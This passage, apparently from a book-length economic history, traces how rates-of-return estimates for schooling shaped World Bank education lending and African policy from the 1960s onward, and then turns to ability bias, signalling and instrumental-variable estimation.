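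Other researchers went on using the compilation. The index EconPapers lists 1,209 citations of Psacharopoulos's 1994 article and 94 of Bennell's African critique.

### Higher education moves up

In a compilation released in 2002 and published in 2004, Psacharopoulos and Patrinos reported an average private return of 10 percent for each year of schooling. They reported that the primary-first pattern still held but that private returns to higher education were rising. Their results by level of education included only six new observations and updated figures for 23 countries, so much of the older evidence remained.

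Their 2018 review was far larger, with 1,120 estimates from 139 countries. Its 705 Mincer coefficients averaged 8.8 percent, the source of the Bank's often-quoted figure of about 9 percent a year. The average rose from 8.7 percent for estimates from before 2000 to 9.1 percent for later ones, although people were spending longer at school. In Colombia, average schooling rose from under five years in the 1960s to over ten by 2013, and the return settled at around 10 percent.

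This stability is good evidence that more schooling goes with higher pay almost everywhere. To compare the levels of schooling, Psacharopoulos and Patrinos had a much smaller set of 166 full-method estimates. The table compares the average social returns from these estimates with the 1980 averages.

| Estimates averaged | Primary | Secondary | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing countries, 1980 compilation | 27% | 16% | 13% |
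| All countries and years, 2018 compilation | 17.5% | 11.8% | 10.5% |
| All countries, estimates since 2000 | – | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Developing countries, estimates since 2000 | – | 10.2% | 16.4% |

Psacharopoulos and Patrinos concluded that the earlier patterns were "upheld and reinforced". Primary schooling still has the highest return when old and new estimates are averaged together. But in the estimates since 2000, higher education has a slightly higher return than secondary overall and a much higher one in developing countries, and there is no figure for primary.

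They still kept the policy advice, writing that countries without universal primary schooling should put the lower levels first and that universities should recover more of their costs from students. In *The Implications of Changing Private Rates of Return to Schooling* (2015), Patrinos had already treated high returns to university as a reason for fair cost recovery instead of a blanket subsidy. That reasoning holds if the returns are private, but a high social return would be a reason to spend more on university, whoever pays.

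### Did the world change, or the measurement?

Some of the change was probably real. The best evidence, reported by Bennell, comes from South Korea, where researchers used the same data sources and method for 1974, 1979 and 1986. The social return to upper secondary school fell from 17.2 to 8.8 percent, while the return to university fell only from 15.4 to 11.2 percent, so university moved from second place to first. The researchers attributed this to secondary schooling becoming so common that it was valuable mainly as a way into college.

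African estimates moved in the same direction. Bennell found that the average social return to primary schooling fell from 29.5 percent in studies using data from before 1980 to 21.4 percent in studies using later data, while the return to secondary schooling rose from 14.7 to 20.5 percent. This is weaker evidence because the two groups of studies cover different countries.

Psacharopoulos and Patrinos explained the continued high returns to university using the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen's idea of a race between education and technology. Enrolment in higher education had tripled since 1970, which should have pushed graduates' pay down, but employers' demand for their skills had also grown.

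The estimates of social returns since 2000 come mostly from high-income countries, with only two from Africa, two from Latin America and one from East Asia. The two African estimates are very high, at 35 percent for higher education in Malawi and 22 percent in South Africa, and they account for much of the 16.4 percent average.

The definition of a social return may have changed too. For Great Britain in 2011, the 2018 review lists a private return to higher education of 12.2 percent and a social return of 30.3 percent, taken from the OECD. The higher social return is hard to reconcile with a definition that mainly adds public costs to the private calculation, since added costs lower the return. The review's list of each country's latest figures also still includes a 1971 estimate for Sierra Leone.

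*The Returns to Education in Africa* avoids differences in method by applying the same methods to recent data from 12 countries. Basic education had the lowest return, at 7 to 10 percent, while upper secondary and higher education returned 25 to 30 percent. Allowing for the risk of unemployment raised the returns, especially for basic education, although Bennell had expected it to lower them. These results give good reason to doubt that primary education now has the highest return in those countries, but without earlier estimates made in the same way, they cannot show whether it once did.

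The compilations cannot settle that question either, because their countries, methods and definitions also changed over time. In half of Bennell's 34 countries, the older estimates had never shown that primary schooling clearly had the highest return, so a higher return to university there today would not be a reversal. The comparison is also becoming harder, because researchers need the pay of workers who never went to school to estimate what primary schooling adds, and surveys find fewer of these workers as primary schooling becomes nearly universal.

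## How the World Bank adopted rates of return, 1963 to 1990

According to the Bretton Woods Project's *Back to basics* (2017), the World Bank's first education credit was $5 million for six schools in Tunisia in 1962. For the next decade and a half, Bank staff justified such loans mainly by manpower planning, which means forecasting how many workers with each skill an economy will need and building schools to match. People who wanted the Bank to consider more than one kind of evidence promoted rates of return as a reform.

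The fullest account comes from Stephen Heyneman, who was recruited by the Bank in 1976 and worked there for 22 years. He helped introduce rates of return and later opposed how his colleagues used them, so he had reasons to exaggerate both his own part and the damage that followed. *World Bank Education Sector* (Lee and Han, 2021) offers a second view from inside the Bank. Kye Woo Lee, who joined as an economist in 1972, remembered some of these years differently.

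### Building schools to fit a forecast

A manpower planner estimates how many workers each occupation will need if the economy grows as planned, then subtracts the workers the country already has. Psacharopoulos (2014), in *60 Years of Returns to Education*, gave the example of a country that had 10,000 electrical engineers in 1970 and was forecast to need 12,000 in 1995, so it would have to train 2,000 more. The calculation leaves out wages. If engineers became scarce and expensive, employers might make do with technicians or train people on the job, but the forecast would stay at 12,000. Psacharopoulos added that forecasters had made gross errors even in their forecasts for teachers.

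The method suited a lender that mostly financed infrastructure. Lee recalled that in the 1960s colleagues doubted whether the Bank should lend for education at all, because they believed growth came from physical capital. The education staff responded by paying for buildings and equipment, especially for vocational and engineering courses, and by using forecasts to argue that the economy needed the graduates.

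Some of these forecasts were based on little evidence. On his first assignment, in Central America in 1972, Lee asked the education ministry for its analysis of the skills the country needed. The ministry promised to send an update by express mail, but it never arrived. Lee wrote the forecast himself in Washington, without consulting the government, and the Bank then put him in charge of the whole loan report.

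Heyneman wrote that reliance on forecasts left the Bank unable to help with primary schools, general secondary schools or most university subjects. It supported one university library but would pay only for engineering books and materials. When he raised primary education with the chief economist for Africa, the economist told him that primary schools were too scattered, had nothing to do with manpower needs and were the business of local government.

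Lee remembered more flexibility than Heyneman did. In 1973 the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, made rural poverty a priority. After that, according to Lee and Han, staff could justify rural basic education by saying it served the poor, and didn't need a manpower forecast. So Heyneman probably overstated how completely manpower planning controlled lending when he arrived.

Manpower planning also changed ordinary secondary schools. Heyneman wrote that the Bank required every secondary school it assisted to have workshops for farming, metalwork, woodwork and, for girls, domestic science. The workshops raised the unit cost by 250 percent, and the schools ended up using them as ordinary classrooms.

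In February 1980 Wadi Haddad, of the Bank's education department, counted the projects that had paid for such "diversified" schooling (his proposal to study them is in the World Bank's *Research* folder for 1978 to 1980). He found it in 79 of the 174 education projects approved between 1963 and 1978, and it received about a fifth of the money. Because the 174 projects cover all kinds of education, the count doesn't show whether Heyneman was right about every secondary school, but it confirms that the Bank spent heavily on diversified schooling.

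Haddad reported recurring problems with teacher training, the use and upkeep of facilities, and the attitudes of staff and students. The Bank could learn from its completion reports how well a country had carried out a project, but not whether diversified schools were a better investment than ordinary ones. Haddad asked for $360,000 to find out, starting with Tanzania and Colombia. Lee recalled that in Latin America many pupils from these schools went on to higher education instead of taking the jobs forecasters had predicted, and that some who did look for work disappointed employers. He mostly blamed the forecasters' assumptions about growth, which the oil crises of the 1970s had upset.

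### The case for other evidence

Mark Blaug, the British economist behind the Thai estimates, had recommended in 1967 that the Bank use rates of return, according to a list of policy documents that Lee and Han drew partly from Psacharopoulos. The recommendation seems to have had little effect for a decade. The Bank expected a cost-benefit analysis for projects in every other sector but formally exempted education. By Heyneman's account, the education staff knew manpower planning well and had no experience with any other kind of economic evidence.

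Heyneman came from the University of Chicago, where he had learned about rates of return from the work of the economist Mary Jean Bowman. On his second day at the Bank, he joined 20 people at a meeting about a loan for vocational schools in Algeria. The economic case for the loan rested on a manpower forecast. Heyneman asked whether there was any other economic evidence, and after a silence the chairman said there was none.

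Manuel Zymelman, the department's chief economist, told him that rates of return were no use for planning because wages were a poor measure of productivity, the evidence took years to collect, and the results could not guide decisions on specific loans. These were serious objections, and Bennell raised similar ones about wages and individual projects some twenty years later. But manpower planning had a worse problem. Its forecasts left out prices, so the Bank could not use them to judge whether a workshop was worth what it cost.

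Heyneman needed a sponsor with more authority than he had, and found one in Aklilu Habte, a former Ethiopian education minister and university president who became the Bank's education director at McNamara's suggestion. Heyneman had drafted a short study that used rates of return to dispute a common view in the Bank that India was overeducated. The paper was moving slowly through layers of mostly sceptical reviewers when Aklilu sent it to the home of his friend David Hopper, the new vice president for South Asia. Hopper's office replied the next day with a one-line memo that read "Damn fine paper." The India division then became more encouraging.

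A second opportunity came from Malawi, where researchers had followed secondary school students into the labour market and asked what they earned. Some had left secondary school after two years and others had finished all four, so the Bank could estimate the return to the last two years. Heyneman described this as the first use of rates of return to judge investment in secondary education in Eastern Africa. He could also cite it as a precedent when others claimed the method was impractical. By his account, the two studies widened the range of education the Bank could support, and neither ranked primary schooling first.

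McNamara also appointed a panel of outside experts that included Bowman. According to Heyneman, the panel warned in its 1978 report that manpower planning was likely to distort lending, and it called for diverse evidence. A document in the World Bank archives confirms that an outside panel examined the whole range of the Bank's education work.

However, some people at the Bank were planning an outside review panel before Heyneman's two studies. In August 1977 his colleague Mats Hultin sent Aklilu a memo, now in the World Bank's *Research* folder for 1975 to 1977, suggesting members. Hultin mentioned earlier lists from April and May 1976, when Heyneman had barely been recruited. Hultin's own suggestions did not include Bowman.

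### The hiring of Psacharopoulos and the 1980 policy paper

Heyneman then proposed that the Bank hire Psacharopoulos, another Chicago graduate, who was teaching at the London School of Economics. Some colleagues asked whether Psacharopoulos cared about anything besides rates of return, and Heyneman reassured them by pointing to his work on equity. The Bank put Psacharopoulos in charge of a research unit in the education department, where he immediately clashed with Zymelman. Heyneman had intended this because, he wrote, the senior economist "had to be neutralized" as long as he opposed other evidence.

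According to Heyneman, the Bank's 1980 education policy paper called for diversity in both its evidence and its lending. It held that general primary and secondary education, higher education and education research were all economically justified under certain conditions. Bennell counted a single mention of rates of return in the paper, which supports Heyneman's description. In 1980 the Bank treated rates of return as one kind of evidence among several and had not yet used them to argue against universities.

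Heyneman gave Psacharopoulos part of the credit for the 1980 paper, but the dates make Psacharopoulos's role uncertain. Haddad cited an April 1979 restricted draft of an education policy paper, while Psacharopoulos worked at the Bank from 1981, according to a 2015 article on the World Economic Forum's website. He could have influenced the final version from outside, since Jamison and colleagues listed him and Bowman in July 1980 as consultants to the Bank's central Development Policy Staff. Heyneman may also have given the paper more weight than other staff did. The list of policy documents in Lee and Han's memoir goes from 1974 to 1990 without including the 1980 paper.

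Work on manpower planning still continued in 1980. The *Inventory list* of the World Bank's education records includes a paper by Zymelman, *Forecasting Manpower Demand*, from July 1980, the same month Psacharopoulos's updated returns appeared.

Rates of return had a great advantage for a bank, because staff could use them to compare a school with a road. Lee described how eager the Bank was for such a figure. In the late 1970s, some staff calculated a rate of return for new secondary schools by counting construction costs as the investment and the rent saved on school buildings as the benefit. The Bank's board praised them for it. Lee thought they had misused the method, because the project aimed to improve learning, which savings on rent do not measure. Psacharopoulos's estimates at least let the Bank base the rate of return on what former pupils earned.

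### The 1986 report

The debt crisis of the 1980s further weakened the case for forecasts. As Lee and Han explained, staff could hardly justify new training courses by the needs of a growing economy when they expected the economy to shrink. Governments also wanted to save money, and Bank economists were studying who could pay for education. The archive inventory includes Jee-Peng Tan's 1983 paper on how much Tanzanians were willing to pay for public secondary schooling. Tan and Alain Mingat followed it with papers on user charges in Malawi and on student loans.

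Psacharopoulos, Tan and Emmanuel Jimenez brought this work together in a 1986 Bank report, *Financing Education in Developing Countries*. They argued that governments should move public money from higher education to primary schools and charge university students tuition. Students from poor families would get loans, and private schools and universities would be freer to expand. Critics later called these proposals the "short menu" because the Bank offered much the same ones to very different countries.

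The three economists presented the list as good for the poor as well as for growth. Psacharopoulos made the same case in his 2014 lecture. He complained that heavy subsidies for higher education benefited the rich, and called student loans "the most efficient and equitable way of financing higher education".

In the imaginary country from earlier, a primary school place costs the state 50 a year. Suppose a university place costs it 1,000. If the state charges each university student half of that, it saves 500, which pays for ten primary pupils. The student probably comes from a richer family than the pupils, and she can borrow her share if she has to. If primary schooling also has a higher social return than university, moving the money raises the country's output.

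On this reasoning, a government could pursue both fairness and efficiency. A 1993 summary quoted in *World Bank Education Policy* (2007) described the central assumption similarly: efficiency, equity and available resources would all increase with more private provision and wider charges.

The plan could fail at several points. A finance ministry might keep the 500 to pay its debts. Banks rarely lend to students without collateral, so the state would have to make the loans and collect the repayments itself. The promised gain in output also depended on the primary-first pattern, which was not clear in half of Bennell's 34 countries. The fairness argument did not depend on that pattern, but it supports only charging university students and gives no basis for choosing whether to spend the proceeds on primary schools, secondary schools or clinics.

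The 1986 list was also much easier to apply than a manpower forecast. Staff had to prepare a new forecast for each country, but they could use a regional average return even where nobody had done a national study. Some staff may have thought the evidence was more independent of the Bank than it was. Lee and Han attributed the finding that primary schooling had the highest return to "research outside the Bank", citing a 1985 article by Psacharopoulos, who had by then worked at the Bank for about four years.

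### Control of policy

When Heyneman arrived in 1976, the education department was part of a central staff that designed policy, commented on all lending operations and could in extreme cases object to a loan. The department's supporters of manpower planning could therefore judge the work of anyone who tried another method. Psacharopoulos later gained a similar position. According to Heyneman, Psacharopoulos moved first to the vice president's office for Latin America, where his list supplied conditions for structural adjustment loans. The Bank makes these loans in exchange for policy changes rather than to fund a particular project. In the late 1980s, Psacharopoulos moved to the office of the Senior Vice President for Policy, a new post above the regional vice presidents.

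Georgetown University's short biography, *George Psacharopoulos*, confirms that he was chief of education research, chief of a human resources division and senior adviser to a vice president responsible for policy, but gives no dates.

Heyneman concluded that the last of these moves gave rates of return a "virtual monopoly" over both policy and lending. His claim is more convincing for policy than for lending. Lee and Han recalled that in the 1980s the Bank added loans for higher education while advising governments to give it a lower priority. Borrowers also had their own rules. Mexico's constitution allowed foreign borrowing only for "productive" sectors, and its officials long refused to count general education as productive. They made an exception for technical secondary schools, which the Bank had financed there since the late 1970s because industry needed the skills.

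According to Lee and Han, even in its 1990 policy paper on primary education, the Bank stressed the higher return to basic education but did not require countries to finish investing in it before turning to other levels.

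## How the advice reached governments and other donors

Foreign aid pays for only a small part of education in most African countries, but it has had a large influence on their education policy. Samoff and Carrol (2003), in *From Manpower Planning to the Knowledge Era*, attribute this influence to how ministries spend their own money. Most of it pays teachers, some pays for buildings, textbooks and boarding, and hardly any is left for trying something new. A minister who wants to change anything therefore often needs a donor and has to consider what the donor wants.

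### Loans agreed with finance ministers

An ordinary Bank project ran for about five years, but Heyneman recalled that the Bank sometimes carried out a structural adjustment loan within a week of approving it. These loans could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and the borrower was usually the finance ministry. Finance ministers therefore agreed to changes in education policy, sometimes over the objections of education ministers.

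Education became part of these loans in Latin America after critics, including UNICEF, complained that adjustment was hurting the poor. Some governments had cut teachers' pay, and rural schools were reportedly suffering. Psacharopoulos responded with the 1986 report's plan to move public money from universities to primary schools, which the Bank could present as protecting the poor.

Finance ministers who were short of money had reason to like the idea of cutting university subsidies, even if they didn't believe in rates of return. In English-speaking Africa, a university place cost the state about nine times the average income per person and about fifty times as much as a primary place, according to figures reproduced in *World Bank Priorities in Education Lending* (Youssef, 2005).

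In Uganda, a major adjustment loan for education in the early 1990s emphasized moving resources from higher to primary education. Other loan conditions protected the primary school budget if prices rose or revenue fell short. The Ugandan government also called for "shifting resources from secondary and tertiary institutions" in its own policy, and Samoff and Carrol note that it used the Bank's rate-of-return argument to justify this.

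How common such terms were depends on what one counts. The researcher Phillip Jones, whose figures Youssef relays, found that the share of the Bank's African education projects involving privatization or sharing costs with families rose from 33 percent in 1980 to 100 percent in 1990. But cost sharing included asking villagers to help pay for school buildings, and only 56 percent of the 1990 projects raised tuition fees. Jones's percentages for 1990 would fit a group of just nine projects. In 1998 the Bank reported education conditions in only 15 percent of its country strategies.

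### Studies, consultants and training

Before each loan, the Bank required studies of the country's schools and economy, most of them led by foreign consultants. Samoff and Carrol cite an estimate that such studies took about 30 percent of the Bank's operational budget. Their informal impression was that the Bank employed, directly or indirectly, more education researchers in Africa than any African university did. The Bank also taught officials directly. Heyneman's work there, for example, included training senior officials from around the world.

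A ministry that wanted a loan had to describe its schools using the Bank's vocabulary, such as dropout, repetition and unemployment among graduates. Samoff and Carrol argue that officials adopted these terms largely to meet the Bank's expectations and take part in donors' discussions. The terms then influenced which problems ministries thought worth fixing, often without any instruction from the Bank. This argument is plausible but hard to test, because an official can write a good loan application without believing the theory behind it.

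Bank advisers had used the same channel in the 1960s to give the opposite advice. Newly independent Tanganyika, later Tanzania, relied on foreign education advisers led by the World Bank. They thought the country most urgently needed people with high-level skills, which meant limiting the growth of primary schools. The government agreed, and its 1965 plan gave top priority to high-level manpower. In 1961, at a UNESCO conference in Addis Ababa, African states had set a target of primary schooling for every child by 1980. So a government's acceptance of the Bank's advice was poor evidence that the advice was right.

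### Jomtien and the other donors

In March 1990 the World Bank, UNESCO, UNICEF and the UN Development Programme held a conference on "Education for All" in Jomtien, Thailand. The participants set a goal of universal primary education by 2000. When that goal was missed, participants at a conference in Dakar in 2000 moved the date to 2015. Later in 2000 the United Nations included the goal in its Millennium Development Goals.

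The economists' ranking was only one reason for the goal. Boissiere described economic, social and human rights arguments for it, and the Addis Ababa target was set before the Bank began using rates of return. Someone who considers schooling a child's right can support it whether it returns 25 percent or 5. By 1990, the rights argument and the economists' ranking both favoured spending more on primary schools, so UNICEF and a finance ministry could support the same policy for different reasons.

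Other donors changed their spending after Jomtien. Samoff and Carrol examined education aid to Africa, excluding World Bank loans, from the governments of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Higher education's share of this aid fell from 26 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 1995 and 6 percent in 1998, while primary education's share rose from 4 percent to 11 percent and then to more than 35 percent. A German aid official quoted by Youssef said that after Jomtien the promotion of higher education had "no longer been popular" with development ministries, and that in Germany basic education had at first gained at the expense of higher education.

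The starting year affects how large the fall looks. Bennell and Furlong found that higher education's share of education aid rose slightly, from 9.2 percent in the early 1980s to 10.8 percent in the early 1990s. In their figures, primary schooling gained mainly at the expense of vocational education, whose share fell from 24.2 to 9.4 percent. The two sets of figures probably classify aid differently, and 1990 may have been an unusually good year for universities. Both show donors moving towards primary schooling, but they differ on which level lost funding.

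### The reaction in Kenya

The 1986 report caused an immediate outcry in East Africa, where newspapers and radio commentators called its argument neocolonial and suggested that the Bank was trying to keep Africa subordinate. The Bank sent Psacharopoulos to Nairobi to explain. As Heyneman remembered it, colleagues thought Kenyans just needed to understand the economics better and see why the proposals were fair. Psacharopoulos came back stunned by a reception that had apparently come close to violence. Heyneman called this the first encounter with an argument "not included in our regressions", and recalled that the Bank dismissed it as just politics. He is the only witness cited here, and he did not say that he was in Nairobi.

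The objection doesn't depend on anyone at the Bank having wanted to hold Africa back, and nothing in his account shows that anyone did. A country that trains few engineers, doctors and economists has to keep hiring foreigners, and it may need foreigners to check a foreign lender's advice. Economists who measure a university's value by its graduates' pay leave out the benefit of relying less on foreigners. Heyneman later argued that only the public can decide what such benefits are worth, and that a poor country may reasonably choose universities over primary schools.

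Psacharopoulos's argument about fairness concerns who should pay for university, so it doesn't answer the Kenyan critics, who were worried about what their country would become without good universities. A better reply would have been that fees could pay for more places, as they later did in Uganda.

The Bank got much of what it wanted in Kenya, though it did not persuade its critics there. Samoff and Carrol describe a project to reform Kenyan higher education that counted as a success because the government met its main policy conditions. Kenya was also the largest African borrower for higher education, with 13 percent of the Bank's lending to the sector in the region. According to research cited by Youssef, two Kenyan universities struck off more than a third of their students in 1996 for not paying fees, and most of those students came from poorer families.

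In the 1986 report, student loans were meant to prevent this. But by Jones's figures, 56 percent of African projects in 1990 raised tuition fees and only 33 percent included a student loan scheme, so some governments were raising fees without the loans that were supposed to make the fees fair.

### The 2014 advice on global goals

As the 2015 deadline for the existing global goals approached, the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks aid spending by costs and benefits, asked economists to assess proposals for the next set. Psacharopoulos (2014) assessed the education proposals in *Benefits and Costs of the Education Targets for the Post-2015 Development Agenda* and gave his results as benefit-cost ratios, the value of the benefits divided by the cost.

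| Target for 2030 | Ratio at a 3% discount rate | Ratio at a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raise preschool enrolment in sub-Saharan Africa from 18% to 59% | 37 | 28 |
| Raise primary enrolment in sub-Saharan Africa from 75% to 100% | 8 | 5 |
| Raise test scores by one standard deviation | 5 | 3 |
| Ensure that pupils complete secondary school | 4 | 3 |

The primary school figures come directly from the old worldwide averages. The 2004 compilation put the social return to primary schooling in sub-Saharan Africa at 25.4 percent. If schooling costs $100 and brings $25.40 a year for ever, the gains are worth $508 at a discount rate of 5 percent, or 5.1 times the cost. At 3 percent they are worth about 8.5 times the cost. Each ratio is the rate of return divided by the discount rate, so the calculation adds no new evidence about primary schooling. If the gains lasted only for a forty-year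 career, the ratio at 3 percent would be about 5.9.

Psacharopoulos then reduced the ratios slightly, because it costs more to reach the last children still out of school. He assumed that the direct cost of a school place would rise by 28 percent, but applied the increase to only a fifth of the total cost because, he wrote, the other four fifths was earnings that pupils gave up. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier view that primary pupils in most countries have no earnings to give up. If they gave up nothing, the whole cost would rise by 28 percent and the ratio at 3 percent would fall from 8.5 to 6.6 rather than 8.0. Primary schooling would still be a good investment, but the ratio depends on the same uncertain assumption about children's work as the original rates of return.

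The preschool figure is even less reliable. Psacharopoulos got it by halving an estimated ratio of 77 for one Kenyan programme, because the programme also improved nutrition. His paper listed ratios of only 3.7 for Bolivia and 3.0 for the Philippines. With either, preschool would have ranked below primary schooling.

He did not endorse the global goals. He wrote that no international education target had ever been met, and that it would cost roughly $17 billion more a year to put the world's 57 million out-of-school children, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa, into primary school. All aid for basic education in low-income countries came to $5.8 billion in 2011. He preferred to concentrate on the places with the highest social returns, and suggested replacing "Education for All" with "Education for Some", meaning the most needy.

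### What happened to lending and budgets

The Bank began lending more for primary schools well before the 1986 report. The table shows Jones's figures for the share of the Bank's education lending that went to each level.

| Level | 1963–69 | 1970–74 | 1975–78 | 1979–83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 0% | 5% | 14% | 24% |
| Secondary | 84% | 50% | 43% | 34% |
| Higher | 12% | 40% | 26% | 18% |
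| Non-formal, such as adult literacy | 4% | 5% | 17% | 24% |

By the early 1980s, higher education's share had fallen to less than half its peak. In 1974, during McNamara's campaign against rural poverty, the Bank had planned to raise the primary share to 27 percent. Rates of return gave staff another argument for a change already under way.

In Africa, lending followed policy even less closely. Samoff and Carrol found that higher education's share of the Bank's education lending there stayed roughly level through the 1980s, when the Bank was most critical of African universities, and fell only in the early 1990s. By 2002 it was just under 20 percent, the same as in the 1960s. Secondary schooling's share fell far more, from 100 percent in 1964 to about 5 percent in 2002. Samoff and Carrol concluded that there was "at most a loose coupling" between the Bank's statements on African higher education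 and its loans.

Governments' own budgets matter more, because they pay for most schooling. *Democracy and education spending in Africa* (Stasavage, 2005) covers 44 countries between 1980 and 1996 and finds that primary schooling accounted for about half of education spending on average. Secondary schools took part of the rest, so most of the money went to levels below university. The typical African government was therefore not neglecting schools to pay for university students, though the Bank's advice could still matter to a country with an unusually expensive university.

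### African universities

By 1990 lecturers at Makerere University in Uganda earned the equivalent of $30 a month. The university had not put up a new building in twenty years, had stopped subscribing to journals and had run out of laboratory chemicals. An African critic quoted by Samoff and Carrol called the Bank's policies "the kiss of death" for higher education on the continent.

The dates do not support blaming the Bank for all of this. Yearly public spending per student in African higher education fell from $6,461 in 1975 to $2,365 in 1983, three years before the report that critics blamed. Enrolment had grown from 21,000 in 1960 to 437,000 in 1983, and many economies were in recession and deep in debt. Uganda had also been through years of political violence. Some governments saw students as a threat and sent soldiers onto campuses.

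The Bank's advice may still have made recovery harder. It gave governments a respectable reason not to restore university budgets, and other donors became less willing to make up the shortfall. Samoff and Carrol doubted that anyone could separate this effect from the others. To measure it, researchers would need to know what governments would have spent without the advice.

Makerere recovered partly by charging fees. Youssef reports that its enrolment rose from 3,361 in 1993/94 to 14,239 in 1999/2000. Fee-paying students accounted for all of the growth, while the number sponsored by the government fell from 2,299 to 1,923. Fees expanded access, as the Bank's economists had predicted, but mostly for families who could pay. Teaching space didn't keep up, and the academic staff association complained that in some courses more than half the students stayed away from lectures because they could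 not find a seat or hear the lecturer.

### Elections and free primary schooling

When multiparty elections spread across Africa in the 1990s, most voters in almost every country lived in the countryside. Primary school was the only formal schooling most of their children were likely to get. Stasavage argued that an unelected ruler mainly fears unrest in the cities, where university students can riot, while an elected one also needs rural votes. He therefore expected elections to raise spending on primary schools but leave university budgets unchanged, because students could riot with or without elections.

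His results mostly fit this prediction. Countries with multiparty elections spent an extra 1.1 percent of national income on education, including an extra 0.45 percent of national income on primary schools. Their university spending did not differ. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect on total education spending remained, but the effect on primary spending became smaller and statistically uncertain. Many countries had also failed to report their spending in many years. A second study, *Democracy and primary school attendance* (Stasavage 2005), used data on individuals as well as countries and found strong signs that democracy led to more primary schooling.

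If donors had been the main cause, countries that relied more on aid should have spent more on education. Stasavage found that they spent less, and the result held when he counted only World Bank aid. But he cited other research in which aid given specifically for education raised education spending almost one for one.

In Uganda's 1996 presidential election, Yoweri Museveni promised free primary schooling for four children in every family. The promise was not meant to be the centrepiece of his campaign, but voters liked it, and he won with 74 percent of the vote. His advisers then told finance ministry officials that they had "to come up with the money". The government abolished the fees in 1997.

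Malawi's newly elected president also abolished primary school fees in 1994. Spending on primary education rose from 1.5 to 2.6 percent of national income within a year, but the increase did not last. Stasavage suggested this was because Malawi's economy was less stable than Uganda's, and because its president depended on votes from his own region and so had less to gain from a popular national policy.

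### Persuasion, pressure and shared aims

A government may adopt a lender's advice because it finds the evidence persuasive, because it needs the money, or because it already wanted the policy. The timing of the decision and what the government does after the money stops can help distinguish these reasons.

Persuasion, pressure and shared aims all seem to have played a part in Uganda. The government repeated the Bank's argument about returns and accepted loans with conditions attached. But it abolished school fees only after an election, several years after the major loan. The election explains Museveni's promise to abolish fees better than the loans do, though the loans probably helped the government keep it. In Kenya the public outcry and the later compliance suggest pressure more than persuasion. The finance ministers who wanted to cut university subsidies are the clearest case of shared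 aims.

The political scientist Peter Haas used the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy aim. He argued that such networks have the most influence when governments are unsure what to do. The economists who promoted rates of return fit the description well. Several had trained or taught at Chicago, they used the same calculations, and they offered similar proposals to very different countries. Haas's idea also helps to explain the trip to Nairobi, because experts who agree on what counts as evidence can easily mistake a political objection for a failure to understand economics.

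It explains less about why governments complied. Kenya's government met the loan conditions even though Kenyan critics rejected the economists' case, and Museveni already knew without economists' advice that parents disliked paying school fees. The experts did not all share a policy aim either, since Heyneman had promoted the method at the Bank but opposed how Psacharopoulos used it.

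## Does schooling cause the higher pay?

In 1993 Psacharopoulos called it an open question whether people with more schooling earn more because of it. Most of the dispute over the Bank's advice left this question aside and concerned costs, averages and politics. If much of the extra pay would have come anyway, a government that builds schools will gain less than the rates of return suggest. Since the early 1990s economists have looked for cases in which an outside event, such as a new law, determined who got more schooling.

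### Ability, family and faulty answers

Because able children tend to stay at school longer, the Mincer regression counts some of the effect of their ability as an effect of school. Economists call this ability bias, and a short formula gives its size:

estimated return = β + γδ

Here β is the true effect of a year of schooling on pay, γ is the effect of ability on pay among people with the same schooling, and δ is the extra ability that goes with each extra year of schooling.

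Suppose a year of schooling raises pay by 7 percent and one more point on an ability test raises it by 5 percent. If people with an extra year of schooling also score 0.4 points higher on average, the regression gives a return of 7 + 5 × 0.4 = 9 percent, of which 2 points come from ability. Fathers who can find their daughters jobs inflate the estimate in the same way if they also keep their daughters at school longer.

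Ability bias can also change the ranking of school levels if, as Bennell thought, it is larger for basic education. If the true returns were 6 percent for primary schooling and 7 percent for university, and ability bias added 4 points to the first and 1 point to the second, the estimates would be 10 and 8 percent. Primary schooling would wrongly appear to have the higher return.

Mistakes in reported schooling usually push the estimate down. A man who left school after eight years but reports ten still earns an eight-year wage, so his answer makes the two extra years look worthless. A man who reports too few years makes short schooling look better paid than it is. If random mistakes make up a tenth of the variation in reported schooling, the 9 percent in the example falls to 8.1 percent, still above the true figure of 7. In real data, nobody knows in advance whether this downward error is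 larger than the upward one.

### Signalling

Even if schooling does raise pay, the reason might not be anything a pupil learns. In 1973 the American economist Michael Spence described a job market in which workers know their own ability but employers don't. If school is easier for able people, they can use a diploma to show employers their ability. Economists call this signalling, and it is the worker's side of the screening described earlier.

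Suppose half of all workers produce goods worth 2,000 a year and the other half produce goods worth 1,000. Employers can't tell them apart, so they pay everyone 1,500. Then a diploma becomes available for a course that teaches nothing. Spread over a career, the money and effort it takes are equivalent to 300 a year for a more productive worker and 1,200 for a less productive one. Employers start to pay 2,000 to people with the diploma and 1,000 to people without it. The more productive workers get the diploma, because 2,000 minus 300 is more than 1,000. The others don't, because 2,000 minus 1,200 is less than 1,000.

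An economist who surveyed these workers would find that the diploma doubled pay, and any one able worker who skipped it would lose money. But total output has not changed, and the country has paid for the schools. Schooling can therefore have a real private return and a negative social return.

The American economist Bryan Caplan argued in his 2018 book *The Case Against Education* that signalling accounts for most of the return to schooling in the United States, perhaps 80 percent. He cited, among other evidence, that the final year of a course, which brings the diploma, raises pay far more than the years before it. The American figures from Heckman and colleagues fit this pattern, though they suspected that men who dropped out were also less able. Pay gaps also widen over a career, which Psacharopoulos and Patrinos cited against screening and which counts against Caplan too. So does the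 Ugandan study of farmers, because farmers have no employer to signal to. Signalling is therefore probably a weaker objection to primary schooling in a farming country than to university degrees in a rich one.

### Instrumental variables

To separate the effect of schooling from the effect of ability, economists often use an instrumental variable, an outside influence that changes schooling but affects pay only through schooling. Suppose a country raises its school-leaving age by a year. Of every 100 pupils, 80 would have stayed on anyway and 20 stay only because of the law. A researcher can estimate the return as follows:

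1. Compare pupils just young enough for the law to cover them with pupils slightly too old for it. The two groups should have the same mix of ability and family background.
2. Measure the difference in average schooling. Twenty pupils in 100 gained a year, so the average rose by 0.2 years.
3. Measure the difference in average pay at the same age. Suppose it is 1.6 percent.
4. Divide the change in pay by the change in schooling. The return is 1.6 ÷ 0.2, or 8 percent a year.

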